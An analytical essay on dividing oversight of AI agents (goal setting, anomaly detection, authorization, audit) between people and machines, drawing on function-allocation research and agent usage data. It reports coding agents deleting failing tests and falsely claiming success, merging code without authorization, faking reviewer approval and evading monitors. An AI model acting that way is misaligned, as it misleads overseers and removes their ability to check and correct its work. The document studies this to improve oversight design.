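# Which oversight functions should stay with humans as AI agents take over work

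## The four oversight functions and how agent work is supervised now

Human oversight of AI agents is the work people do to direct the agents and to catch and correct their mistakes. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser, without a person directing each step. For example, a program that opens a tax form, fills it in and files it is an agent, but a chatbot that only explains the form is not.

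Programmers took up agents early. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that software engineering accounted for nearly half of outside developers' tool use through Claude, the company's model family, around the turn of 2026. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to a later Anthropic usage study.

Someone who used to write code all day now tells an agent what to write (goal setting), watches it for problems (anomaly detection), approves or stops its actions (authorization), and checks the result (audit). People tend to call all of this supervision, but it includes at least these four oversight functions. They require different abilities, so a person or machine that is good at one may be poor at another.

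### One repair, four functions

Suppose an online shop has started charging some customers sales tax twice. An engineer asks a coding agent to find out why and fix it, but to leave the payment records alone. This is goal setting, which covers both what the agent should achieve and the limits it must respect. Like most requests, this one is incomplete, because the engineer has not said whether to refund the customers who already paid too much.

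The agent searches the code, finds two places that both add the tax, deletes one of them and runs the tests. Three tests fail, so the agent edits the tests. Noticing this is anomaly detection. It matters because a failing test may be evidence that the repair is wrong, and editing the test removes that evidence. Next the agent asks to put the new version on the live site, and allowing or refusing that step is authorization. A week later a colleague audits the work by reading the log, recalculating the tax on a sample of orders, and checking whether the repair held and whether the agent stayed within its limits.

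Real agents have tampered with tests too. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from the research organization Transluce, describes an agent asked to update a set of tests. It failed to convert one, deleted it, and then declared the tests converted, with a green check mark. The deletion appeared in the agent's recorded reasoning, so a supervisor could have caught it there, but not from the check mark alone. In other sessions, agents merged changes into the main code without authorization or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

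### Performing, holding authority, answering for

A person can keep an oversight function by performing it, holding authority over it, or answering for it. For example, the engineer can authorize the release of the repaired tax code herself, by reading the change and pressing the button. She can hold authority over releases by writing the rules that an automated reviewer applies and keeping the power to overrule it, though she never sees most releases. An automated reviewer is a model or rule set that allows, blocks or escalates an agent's actions in place of a person. Or she can answer for the release, which makes her responsible for the result whether or not she looked at anything.

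People often have one of these without another. A manager who signs off forty releases in one afternoon, at a company where nobody would accept a refusal, authorizes them and will answer for them but has no real authority. A finance director who sets a spending limit has authority over thousands of payments without authorizing any of them.

Much of the disagreement over keeping "a human in the loop" comes from confusing who authorizes each action, who has authority over the agent, and who answers for the damage it causes. When somebody says that people must authorize what agents do, one listener pictures a person approving every action and another pictures a person who could stop the agent if necessary. Anthropic, for instance, opposes rules requiring people to approve every action. It argues that such rules create friction without necessarily improving safety, and that policy should focus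 on whether people are in a position to monitor agents and intervene effectively. The company sells agents and gains from less friction, so its view deserves some caution. Even if the argument is right, it applies only to requiring approval of each action. It is not a reason to take away people's authority over the agent, and it does not settle who answers for the damage.

### Misses, false alarms and what can be undone

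A person or system that checks an agent can let a bad action through (a miss) or stop a good one (a false alarm). A stricter checker usually has fewer misses but more false alarms, and how worthwhile that is depends on the base rate, the share of actions or outputs that are bad.

Zhang provides a rare measurement of a base rate. In 8,600 real coding sessions, agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% and evaded monitoring in around 2%. Suppose a checker catches 90% of severe misreports and wrongly flags 5% of honest sessions. Out of 1,000 sessions, 20 would contain a severe misreport, and the checker would catch 18 of them. It would also flag 49 of the 980 honest sessions, so the supervisor would receive 67 warnings, nearly three-quarters of them false. With a base rate of 0.2% and the same checker, about 97% of the warnings would be false.

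The number of actions a checker blocks is a different quantity from the base rate. Anthropic's live monitors blocked about one in every 47,000 of the more than one billion agent decisions the company analyzed for August 2026, according to 杨 in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*. 杨 points out that this rate does not measure how often the agents erred. Some of the more than 20,000 blocked decisions were presumably false alarms, and the count cannot include errors the monitors missed.

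Escalation means that an agent or an automated reviewer passes a decision to a person. Whether a decision is worth escalating depends a good deal on whether the action is reversible, meaning that someone can undo it in time and without too much expense or disruption. An engineer can restore yesterday's version of a file, but nobody can unsend an email to a customer. People can still fix a missed mistake after an audit if the action is reversible, but otherwise somebody has to catch it beforehand.

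Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent), and Claude judged 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, irreversible. This figure is weak support for limiting human review to those calls, because it relies on Claude's own judgment and Claude assessed each call without seeing how the calls added up. For example, copying a customer list into a folder is reversible until a later step makes the folder public.

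### Before, during and after

Supervisors can step in at three points. They can approve or reject each action before it happens, while the agent waits at an approval prompt. They can let the agent run and monitor it, interrupting if needed. Or they can review the finished work. The later they step in, the less the agent has to wait, but the more harm it may already have done.

Claude Code originally asked users for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 93% of these prompts, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) links to approval fatigue, the drift toward approving without reading. By August 2026, automated review had replaced that default, the software vendor Unless reports in *Approval is not oversight* (2026).

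The best evidence on how users choose to supervise agents predates that change. For its autonomy study, published in February 2026, Anthropic analyzed interactive Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of them on full auto-approval, with no approval prompts. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts to when it stops.

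Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise agents. New users check each step and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the same increase as small, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit, since the interruption rate rose by only four percentage points but nearly doubled. Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more human input anyway.

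The larger problem is that an interruption rate measures how often people stop the agent, but not whether they stop it at the right moments. In the other 91% of turns, the agent may have been working well, or the user may have missed something. Distinguishing these cases would require knowing how often turns go wrong.

The reasons for interrupting also varied, so the near-doubling does not show that vigilance nearly doubled. In 32% of cases, people supplied missing technical context or a correction, which comes closest to anomaly detection. In 17%, Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. In 7%, people wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or deploying the result. In 5%, they had changed their requirements, which is goal setting mid-task.

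Claude also stops on its own, and on harder tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In about 35% of its stops, Claude offered the user a choice between approaches, and in another 13% it tried to clarify a vague request, so nearly half of its stops left a question about goals or plans to a person. It asked for approval or confirmation in only 11%. These stops are useful, but they depend on the agent noticing that something is uncertain. The agent in Zhang's example did not stop to ask before it deleted a test and announced success.

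Most agent turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. A person who approved every action during 45 minutes of work would lose most of the benefit of having an agent. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

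Outside Claude Code, people are also less involved in harder tasks. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds because Claude classified the calls and sometimes counted human involvement where there was none.

All of this evidence comes from one company's customers, and mostly from programming, where a supervisor can run the code and see whether it works. Checking an agent's legal memo can take as much expertise as writing it. Anthropic expects that in such fields the shift from approving actions to monitoring them will be slower or take a different form.

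### How much of the work agents lead

Two of the leading AI developers have published figures on how far agents have taken over their own research. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning that the AI does most of the work while people give high-level instructions and supervise, as Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). 杨 writes that this share was below 1% in February, and that by August Claude at least collaborated in more than 90% of the work. Claude did not run fully on its own in any of the work that Anthropic measured. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company says it wants to let the public track how much of AI development is done by AI and how well people oversee the agents that do it.

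Google DeepMind's numbers seem more conservative. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, concludes that parts of AI research are becoming automated but that humans remain involved. *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, gives the company's internal statistics for September. AI completed 91.3% of code changes, but only 11.9% of merge requests counted as fully autonomous, meaning that they took fewer than three rounds of human instruction. For the rest, people still set the direction, corrected the agent or rewrote core parts.

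The 91.3% and the 88.1% are compatible because the first describes who wrote the code and the second describes who steered. Agents now do most of the production, but people still do a good deal of the goal setting and correcting. The 88.1% doesn't measure how much thought went into the steering, since an engineer who typed "go on" three times counts the same as one who rewrote a module by hand. The split may also have moved since September. In an interview published on November 29, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help scientists build their successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

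Slowing agent work to the speed at which a person reads would be hard. By 杨's account, about 30,000 agents were working inside Anthropic at once in August, and a billion decisions a month averages more than 370 a second. No staff could approve those one at a time. People will hand over some of their supervisory work, and to some extent they already have.

Which functions they should hand over is less obvious. A machine may lack what a function needs, such as knowledge of what the company wants or independence from the agent it is checking. A person may lack the attention it needs by the two-hundredth prompt of the day, and some researchers argue that years of supervising erode the skill it requires. So goal setting, anomaly detection, authorization and audit each have to be examined separately to see whether, as agents do more, the function suffers when people hand it over or when they keep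 it.

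## Methods for dividing functions between people and machines

Function allocation means deciding which of a system's functions people should perform and which machines should perform. Human-factors engineers, who study how people work with machines, have argued about how to do this since the early 1950s, first for air traffic control and later for cockpits, nuclear plants and drones. Their methods differ mainly in what a designer has to know beforehand. Some require only a general idea of what people and machines are good at, while others require error rates, costs or a model of the whole job. Engineers devised these methods mostly with autopilots and control rooms in mind, and every method has some problem when the machine is an AI agent.

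### Comparing abilities: the Fitts list

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air navigation and traffic control in the United States. He and nine co-authors included 11 statements, now known as the Fitts list, about where people or machines had the advantage. A designer who applies the list literally breaks a job into functions, compares people and machines on each one, and gives the function to whichever does it better.

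| Better in 1951 | Ability | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People | Detecting very faint light or sound | Overturned, by sensors more than by AI |
| People | Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Largely overturned |
| People | Improvising and using flexible procedures | Partly overturned: agents change plans when a step fails, sometimes in ways nobody wanted |
| People | Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Overturned for written knowledge, but not for what nobody wrote down |
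| People | Reasoning inductively | Overturned in many fields: machine learning is induction from examples |
| People | Exercising judgment | Disputed |
| Machines | Responding quickly, and applying force smoothly and precisely | Holds, though an agent may take minutes to respond |
| Machines | Performing repetitive, routine tasks | Weaker for agents, which can handle the same request differently each time |
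| Machines | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely | Weaker: nobody can easily remove one fact from a trained model |
| Machines | Reasoning deductively, including computation | Holds |
| Machines | Doing many different things at once | Holds more strongly than in 1951 |

Some of these statements stopped being true long before AI agents arrived. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, De Winter and Dodou (2011) noted that computers were already better than people at chess and, in certain circumstances, at recognizing faces and reading lips.

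Judgment is the hardest function to assign. In *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed 123 papers. Nearly all the papers that discussed keeping people in the loop left the decisions to people. The reviewers say this is because machines cannot yet develop and exercise judgment. But the papers go back to the 1980s, so their agreement is weak evidence about AI agents in 2026.

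Critics also thought the comparison between people and machines was uninformative. The psychologist James Reason argued in 1987 that a machine should do any task engineers can describe exactly, and that only a person can do the rest. Language models have undermined the second claim, because they have learned from examples to perform many tasks that nobody has described exactly.

To explain why people still use the list, De Winter and Dodou suggest judging it as a scientific theory, by criteria such as plausibility, simplicity and how widely it applies. They think it captures the most important regularity in automation, which is that people automate what machines do better. It has no equations and applies to a factory as well as to a cockpit. More detailed alternatives tend to work only in narrow cases. For example, researchers used one to time the messages a car displayed, estimating workload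 from the driver's age, the car's speed and the curve of the road.

That explains the list's popularity well, but it doesn't establish how engineers should divide functions. Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that he had fallen into the trap of trying to make a list, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

Comparisons of ability also go out of date, which is a serious problem for oversight. A company that leaves authorization to people because they have better judgment loses that reason once a model's judgment overtakes theirs. Two other reasons, that the checker should be independent of the agent and that somebody has to answer for the result, still apply however good the model becomes.

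Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, compares people and machines by how much uncertainty a task involves. Keeping an aircraft level is a practiced skill supported by good sensors and quick feedback, so an autopilot does it better than a pilot. A US Airways captain needed knowledge and a sense of the whole situation to decide to ditch in the Hudson River after the engines failed in 2009. The comparison is partly dated, since agents now do plenty of knowledge work, but her warning about uncertainty has held up better. She points out that an optimization program can only account for the variables its designers thought to include. Agents are more flexible, but an agent repairing the sales tax code still won't account for a refund that somebody in finance promised a customer over the phone.

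### Leftover allocation

Many engineers skip the comparison, automate everything they can, and leave people the rest, a method called leftover allocation. Cummings calls automating as much as possible the predominant engineering viewpoint, and writes that many control engineers see the human as "a mere disturbance in the system". The designer only needs to know what the machine can do, and nobody designs the set of functions left to people.

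Johnson's *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, a Georgia Tech report for NASA, describes which tasks remain for an airline pilot as automation takes over others. In the most automated arrival the report considers, the automation flies the aircraft and manages its route, and the tasks left to the pilot don't form a coherent role. The pilot still lowers the flaps and landing gear, because nobody has automated those, and works through the checklists. The pilot also has to check that the automation is following the right route, although nobody explicitly assigned that job.

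Leftover allocation is simple, and Johnson credits this way of thinking with advancing automation and contributing to some highly reliable systems. It works best when engineers know the conditions under which they can trust the machine. Engineers design an autopilot for a fixed range of conditions, and it can fail abruptly outside that range, so the pilot has to watch for the limits. Nobody has defined such a range for a general-purpose agent, which will accept almost any request, including ones it handles badly.

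The work left to people also changes with each new model. Today the supervisor of a coding agent might be left with typing passwords, clicking approval prompts, taking over tasks the agent gave up on, and taking the blame. Few people would choose this set of tasks for a supervisor. Taking over the abandoned tasks may be the hardest part of the job, which is one of the "ironies of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Many of the papers that Dickerson and colleagues reviewed argue that engineers should not automate every task they can.

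### Stages and levels

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were working on remotely operated undersea vehicles, published a scale of ten levels of automation. As an example of how it works, the finance manager of the shop that charged sales tax twice might ask an agent to deal with the customers who overpaid. The level descriptions follow the later wording that Cummings reprints.

| Level | What the computer does | The refunds |
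|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The manager finds and repays the customers herself |
| 2 | Offers all the options | The agent lists every way to repay them |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It shortlists card refunds and store credit |
| 4 | Suggests one | It recommends card refunds |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | It sends the refunds once she approves |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | It sends them at 5 p.m. unless she stops it |
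| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It sends them and reports |
| 8 | Informs the person only if asked | It sends them and reports if she asks |
| 9 | Informs the person only if it decides to | It sends them and may or may not report |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It decides who gets money, whatever she thinks |

A single level of automation is too crude for most tasks. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. The designer breaks the task into these stages and sets a level for each, which can differ from stage to stage. The refund agent might collect the order records without asking anyone, calculate how much the shop owes each customer and report the totals, wait for approval of the final list, and then send 3,000 payments by itself.

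The profile helps a designer spot an easily missed weakness in having a human approve the refunds. The manager sees only what the agent collected and calculated, so if it overlooked everyone who paid by gift card, she can't tell from the list. In *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) argue that in research, too, whoever controls which evidence and alternatives people see can shape a decision without having the final say. They count human approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, request further checks, and override the recommendation in practice.

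Newer scales for AI agents build on this work. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea to Sheridan and Verplank and adopts a five-level scale based on the user's role. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) lists those roles as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) instead grades what people allow an agent to do, which may be much less than what it can do. At its third level, an agent's actions need human approval, must be reversible, or must come with a way to limit the damage. At the fourth, people set the goals, success criteria and limits beforehand and no longer approve individual actions.

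Levels of automation work less well as labels for whole systems. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, cite a US aviation report on airlines that based their policies on a strict hierarchy of levels. Several dropped it after some experience, because pilots switch the autopilot, autothrottle and other features on and off independently, in combinations that don't fit a single hierarchy. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

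AI agents mix levels of automation even more. Within a minute, a coding agent may read files freely, edit some of them and report the change, and ask before deploying the result. Averages hide these differences. A company could truthfully say that AI leads a quarter of its research even if AI leads every step of one line of research. For this reason, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) recommends that developers disclose the automation level for each category of task and flag any line of research in which AI leads every task.

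The level of automation can also change during work. An NRC report on adaptive automation describes systems that adjust it in real time, for example when an operator is overloaded or performing badly. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) distinguishes these from adaptable systems, in which the person chooses the level. It cites a review that generally favored adaptable systems on workload and performance, though the research was limited. People can also be too busy to change the level when they most need to.

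*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching oversight of agents to the risk and reversibility of each action, and relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability. But it is hard to decide what reliability means. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (Baber, Waterson and colleagues, 2024) divides trust in a teammate into capability, predictability and integrity, where integrity includes staying within the team's goals and rules. Baber and colleagues tried this only on four simulated agents in a maze, but the distinction is useful. An agent that completes a thousand tasks in a row has shown capability and predictability, but it may still lack integrity and, for example, delete a test it can't convert.

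### Expected cost

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a numerical criterion for choosing between a person and a machine to detect failures. For each candidate, the designer needs the miss rate *m*, which is the share of bad actions it lets through, and the false-alarm rate *f*, the share of good actions it stops. The designer also needs the base rate *p*, the cost of a miss *C_M* and the cost of a false alarm *C_F*. Leaving aside any benefits of correct decisions, the expected cost per action is

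*p·m·C_M + (1 − p)·f·C_F*

and the candidate with the lower cost gets the job.

In an invented example, an agent pays a company's supplier invoices. Letting through a bad payment costs $2,000 on average, and holding up a good one costs $20. A clerk would miss 30% of the bad payments and stop 1% of the good ones. An automated reviewer would miss 10% of the bad payments and stop 5% of the good ones.

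Suppose 2% of payments are bad. The clerk's misses cost 0.02 × 0.30 × $2,000 = $12.00 per payment, and the clerk's false alarms cost 0.98 × 0.01 × $20, or about $0.20. The automated reviewer's misses cost $4.00 per payment and its false alarms cost $0.98. Its total is less than half the clerk's, so the company assigns it the job. Then the company cleans up its supplier records, and only one payment in 2,000 is bad.

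| Share of bad payments | Clerk | Automated reviewer | No checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $12.20 | $4.98 | $40.00 |
| 0.05% | $0.50 | $1.10 | $1.00 |

The clerk now gets the job, although neither checker has changed. When bad payments are rare, most of the automated reviewer's cost comes from false alarms, and the clerk raises fewer of them. The clerk is the better choice when fewer than about 0.2% of payments are bad, and the automated reviewer is better above that rate.

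At the lower base rate, paying every invoice unchecked is cheaper than using this automated reviewer. The formula also omits the clerk's wages. If reading an invoice takes a dollar's worth of time, the clerk costs $1.50 per payment, and not checking is the cheapest option. A sensible company might still want a checker, because the $2,000 is an average and one bad payment could be large enough to bankrupt the company. An expected value gives no extra weight to that risk.

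Getting the numbers is harder. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a complaint from 1985 that allocation methods depended on large amounts of data about human performance, which did not exist and "probably never will". With AI agents, the machine's performance has become easier to measure, because a company can run an automated reviewer overnight on thousands of recorded actions whose right answers it already knows. Measuring the clerk is slower, and the clerk's miss rate may not stay at 30% once bad payments become rare and the work becomes dull.

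Agents also create problems that a failing pump does not. A new model can change both the base rate and the kinds of error. If the automated reviewer runs on the same model as the agent, it may share the agent's blind spots. Some agents evade monitoring, so a miss rate measured on accidental errors will be too low. The criterion also suits only functions with a right answer that somebody can eventually establish. It can help with anomaly detection and authorization, but not with setting goals, because nobody can calculate a miss rate for a goal.

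### Analyzing the whole work system

An allocation can assign every function to a person or machine that can perform it well and still fail because the functions fit together badly. Johnson's team drew on several research traditions to list eight problems to look for, including excessive workload, incoherent sets of tasks, automation that interrupts people, and mismatches between responsibility and authority.

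When a machine has the authority to act but a person is responsible for the outcome, the person has to monitor the machine, which takes time even if it is in nobody's job description. In the worst case, the person takes the blame but cannot judge what the machine is doing or intervene. Researchers have called this a double bind since the 1980s.

Johnson gives the example of an American Airlines Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The chart and the flight computer's database used the same one-character code for two waypoints. When the controller directed the flight to one of them, the pilots selected the other, and the aircraft followed its new route into a mountain. The flight computer managed the path, but the pilots were still responsible for making sure it was safe.

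The team simulated an airliner's arrival and approach to find such problems at the design stage. They compared four divisions of work, from highly automated to mostly manual, across four scenarios, three styles of pilot behavior and three limits on how much the pilot could handle at once, for a total of 144 combinations. Among other things, they counted the monitoring actions that mismatches added to the pilot's work.

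This kind of analysis takes far more effort than using a list or a scale, and requires a model of the work. An airliner's arrival follows a published procedure, but an agent makes up much of its procedure as it goes, so nobody can simulate every step in advance. Designers can still map the conditions the agent works under, such as its permissions, when it must escalate, and who is responsible for what.

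Zheng and colleagues propose a lighter version that suits agents better. For each activity, the designer records who performs it and who has authority over the resulting decisions. They point out that a "critic" agent may find a problem but lack the authority to stop the work. In the tax repair, a reviewing agent could flag the edited tests at 2 a.m., but the release could still go out because the only person who can block it is an engineer who is asleep.

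US nuclear regulators include function allocation in their safety reviews. NUREG-0711, the NRC's guidance for reviewing an applicant's human-factors program, covers functional requirements analysis and function allocation in its fourth section. The applicant has to work out which functions the plant needs to meet its goals and how to divide them between operators and machines. Dickerson and colleagues reduce allocation to two questions: whether full automation is mandatory, for example for safety, and whether it is achievable. The answer to both is rarely yes, so people and machines usually share the work.

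They illustrate this with a ruptured tube in a steam generator. The reactor normally shuts itself down, and if it doesn't, the operator shuts it down. The operator then follows a procedure to isolate the damaged generator. Meanwhile, natural circulation moves cooling water over the fuel without anyone controlling it.

That last step suggests an easily overlooked option for AI agents: removing the need for a person or a machine to do the checking. If the agent repairing the tax code has no password for the payment records, neither a person nor an automated reviewer needs to catch it altering them. Somebody still has to maintain this arrangement, as with natural circulation. Dickerson and colleagues warn that a valve left closed after maintenance can defeat passive cooling, and an old password left in a settings file could similarly give the agent access to the payment records.

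The current NUREG-0711 dates from 2012, and its main technical basis for function allocation dates from 1983. Dickerson and colleagues doubt that these older methods will work for plants where operators, AI and passive safety features share functions. Research has not supplied an obvious replacement. About 39% of the papers they reviewed offered purely qualitative methods, and only 24% offered quantitative ones.

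### What happens when the automation fails

A company choosing a level of automation would want to know how people perform when the machine breaks down. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree meant a higher level, a later stage, or both. For each experiment they calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to +1.

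More automation went with better routine performance (+0.51, from 16 studies) but worse performance when the automation failed and people had to take over (−0.34, from nine studies). The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. People's awareness of what was going on also declined somewhat as automation increased (−0.29).

The trade-off looked much steeper where automation moved from analyzing information to selecting actions. For the refund agent, that is the move from working out who overpaid to deciding whom to repay. In the six studies that covered this move, the correlations were +0.68 and −0.90, but the −0.90 is very unreliable because only two of the six measured how people performed after a breakdown.

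The papers in Dickerson and colleagues' review overwhelmingly recommended moderate automation, around levels 5 and 6, where a person approves each action or has time to veto it, but Onnasch's team found no clear optimum. Each increase in automation seemed to add some risk, so they doubted simple rules such as "medium is best". They did advise keeping people involved in selecting and carrying out actions wherever taking over after a failure is a serious concern.

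Jamieson and Skraaning object that all but four of the 18 studies used students as participants. In those four, they see little evidence that more automation has predictable effects on professionals doing complex work. They examined the idea in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), using expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. The crews tested a pressure relief system either manually or using computerized procedures with one of three degrees of automation. More automation did not make them worse at dealing with a valve that failed to close, and their measured awareness of the situation improved.

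In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply that the study needed the automation to fail, but only a valve did. The computerized procedures kept working, so it's hardly surprising that they did no harm. They add that the awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew what the readings were. The study also didn't measure routine performance and may have had too few crews to detect a difference. Operators reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation. Wickens and colleagues nevertheless accept that the effect remains unproven in complex, real workplaces.

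The reply is persuasive about what the plant study tested, and the distinction also applies to AI agents. An agent that helps an engineer investigate a crashed server is like the computerized procedures, while one that crashes the server is like the automation in the lumberjack experiments. Oversight exists mainly for the second case. The evidence that people cope worse with such failures as automation increases comes mostly from students, and none of these experiments involved anything like a modern agent, so the evidence is a reason to test whether supervisors can take over but doesn't prove that they can't.

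### Can functions simply change hands?

Some researchers reject dividing functions by comparing people with machines. Nehemiah Jordan argued in 1963 that such comparisons are a mistake and that people and machines complement each other. He said that engineers who describe people in the same terms as machines will always find a way to replace the people. He added that when a field makes no progress despite hard work, the cause is probably faulty concepts rather than a shortage of facts.

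In 2002, Sidney Dekker and David Woods rejected the "false idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses", along with the assumption that a machine can take over one function while the rest of the job stays the same. Automating a function changes what people do and creates new strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones. They recommended that designers work on making automation cooperate well with people instead of asking who does what.

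Giving one function to a machine can change the functions that stay with people. When an engineer hands coding to an agent but keeps reviewing, for example, reviewing becomes a different and harder job. She used to learn how the code worked by writing it, such as where an online shop's software calculates tax. Now she has to review code she has never seen, so a review that used to take five minutes takes an hour, or she skims it.

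Defenders of function allocation reply that the alternative is too vague to use. De Winter and Dodou argue that theories of teamwork offer useful insight but are hard to test and give no explicit answer about whether to automate a given function. They also note that the 1951 report, in addition to its list, warned that people may fail to monitor complex machines successfully and may lose skills they rarely use, and recommended giving people active roles. The National Academies cite a similar defense of levels of automation by David Kaber and Mica Endsley, who argue that levels need not be fixed and that designers have to make these decisions anyway.

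Jamieson and Skraaning are not persuaded by the claim that levels of automation are the best tool available. They argue that people may reject a theory that predicts badly even if they have no replacement ready. That is a fair point about science, but it doesn't help a company that is about to install an agent and must decide what to permit, such as whether the agent can release code.

Dekker and Woods's objection is most useful as a warning that a company should review the functions people kept each time it gives another one to an agent. The person setting goals may no longer know the system well enough to set sensible ones, and the auditor may no longer be able to follow the work.

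## Setting goals, limits and plans

Supervisors who no longer follow the work closely might be tempted to let the agents set the goals too. Agents can already do much of the work that goes into setting a goal, such as finding out what is possible, noticing gaps in a request and proposing a plan. Choosing the goal itself may take a person only a minute, but it is the hardest part of supervision to hand over.

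Goal setting has roughly five steps. The table shows how people and AI agents might divide them at the online shop whose software charged some customers sales tax twice.

| Step | What an agent can draft | What only a person with authority can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the objective | Causes of the double charge, possible repairs, their costs | Whether to repair it now, and whether to compensate past customers |
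| Stating constraints | A list of files and records the repair could affect | Which of them are off limits |
| Resolving ambiguity | Facts from the code, and questions with likely answers | Answers that depend on what the shop wants |
| Approving a plan | The plan, alternatives and objections | Acceptance of the trade-offs |
| Changing the goal midway | A warning that new findings undermine the goal | The decision to keep, change or drop it |

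Experienced developers already share the work in roughly this way. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 of them at work and analyzed 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026. Many developers focused their effort on planning and used agents to find holes in their plans. Some had the agent interview them until nothing was unclear, and others had one agent write a plan and a second criticize it until the two agreed. The developers set the boundaries, such as which files the agent could change and what it must not start. The researchers chose threads with a lot of discussion of supervision, so these habits are probably better than average.

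### Why a goal has no miss rate

Whether an agent edited a failing test is a matter of fact, so a company can let whichever person or machine misses fewer of these edits check for them.

Suppose the shop has to choose between refunding customers' cards and offering store credit worth slightly more. An agent can calculate the cost of each, forecast the complaints and check the law. If both options are legal and affordable, no further fact decides between them. The owner may choose card refunds because she would hate to receive store credit herself, and that is not an error even if it costs more. Her decision makes card refunds the shop's goal, so an agent's choice can only be judged against hers. Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025) give a domestic example in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*. Parents may read bedtime stories to their children themselves, though an AI could do it, because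 they value closeness over convenience.

The argument covers only final goals, and most of an agent's goals are means to other goals. "Add the tax in only one place" is a good subgoal if it stops the double charge and a bad one if it doesn't, so an agent may well choose subgoals better than a person. The person giving instructions is also not always the authority on what the goal is, since an engineer, for example, works toward her company's goals and can misunderstand them.

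People can also choose goals that are wrong by other people's standards. If the owner decided to keep the extra money, her customers and the tax office could rightly object. An agent might be the first to point this out, and perhaps it should refuse to help, but neither would give it the authority to choose a different goal for the shop.

### Predicting what people want

People leave out a great deal when they say what they want, and an agent might fill the gaps more accurately than they would. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 100 recorded coding sessions. In 56% of them, the first instruction omitted requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, the agent could have found 52% in the project itself.

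In the researchers' example, a shop's checkout keeps timing out and a user asks an agent to make it retry the payment. The logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through, so an agent that follows the instruction literally will charge customers twice. An agent that reads the logs first can serve the user better than by following her instruction literally. It still hasn't chosen a goal for her, since she never wanted to charge anyone twice, and whether a retry does so is a fact about the software. The other 48% of the added requirements are harder to predict because they weren't evident from the project, although an agent that had read the user's email might have guessed some.

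Agents are still poor at finding even the requirements that a project reveals. Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks in which the user is unaware of some requirements but an agent can discover all of them. The success rates of eight frontier models were 53 to 67 percentage points lower when they got the user's partial instruction instead of a full specification. Prompting them to treat the instruction as evidence helped, but a planning mode did not close the gap. Agents often fixed the case the user had reported but missed the general rule behind it.

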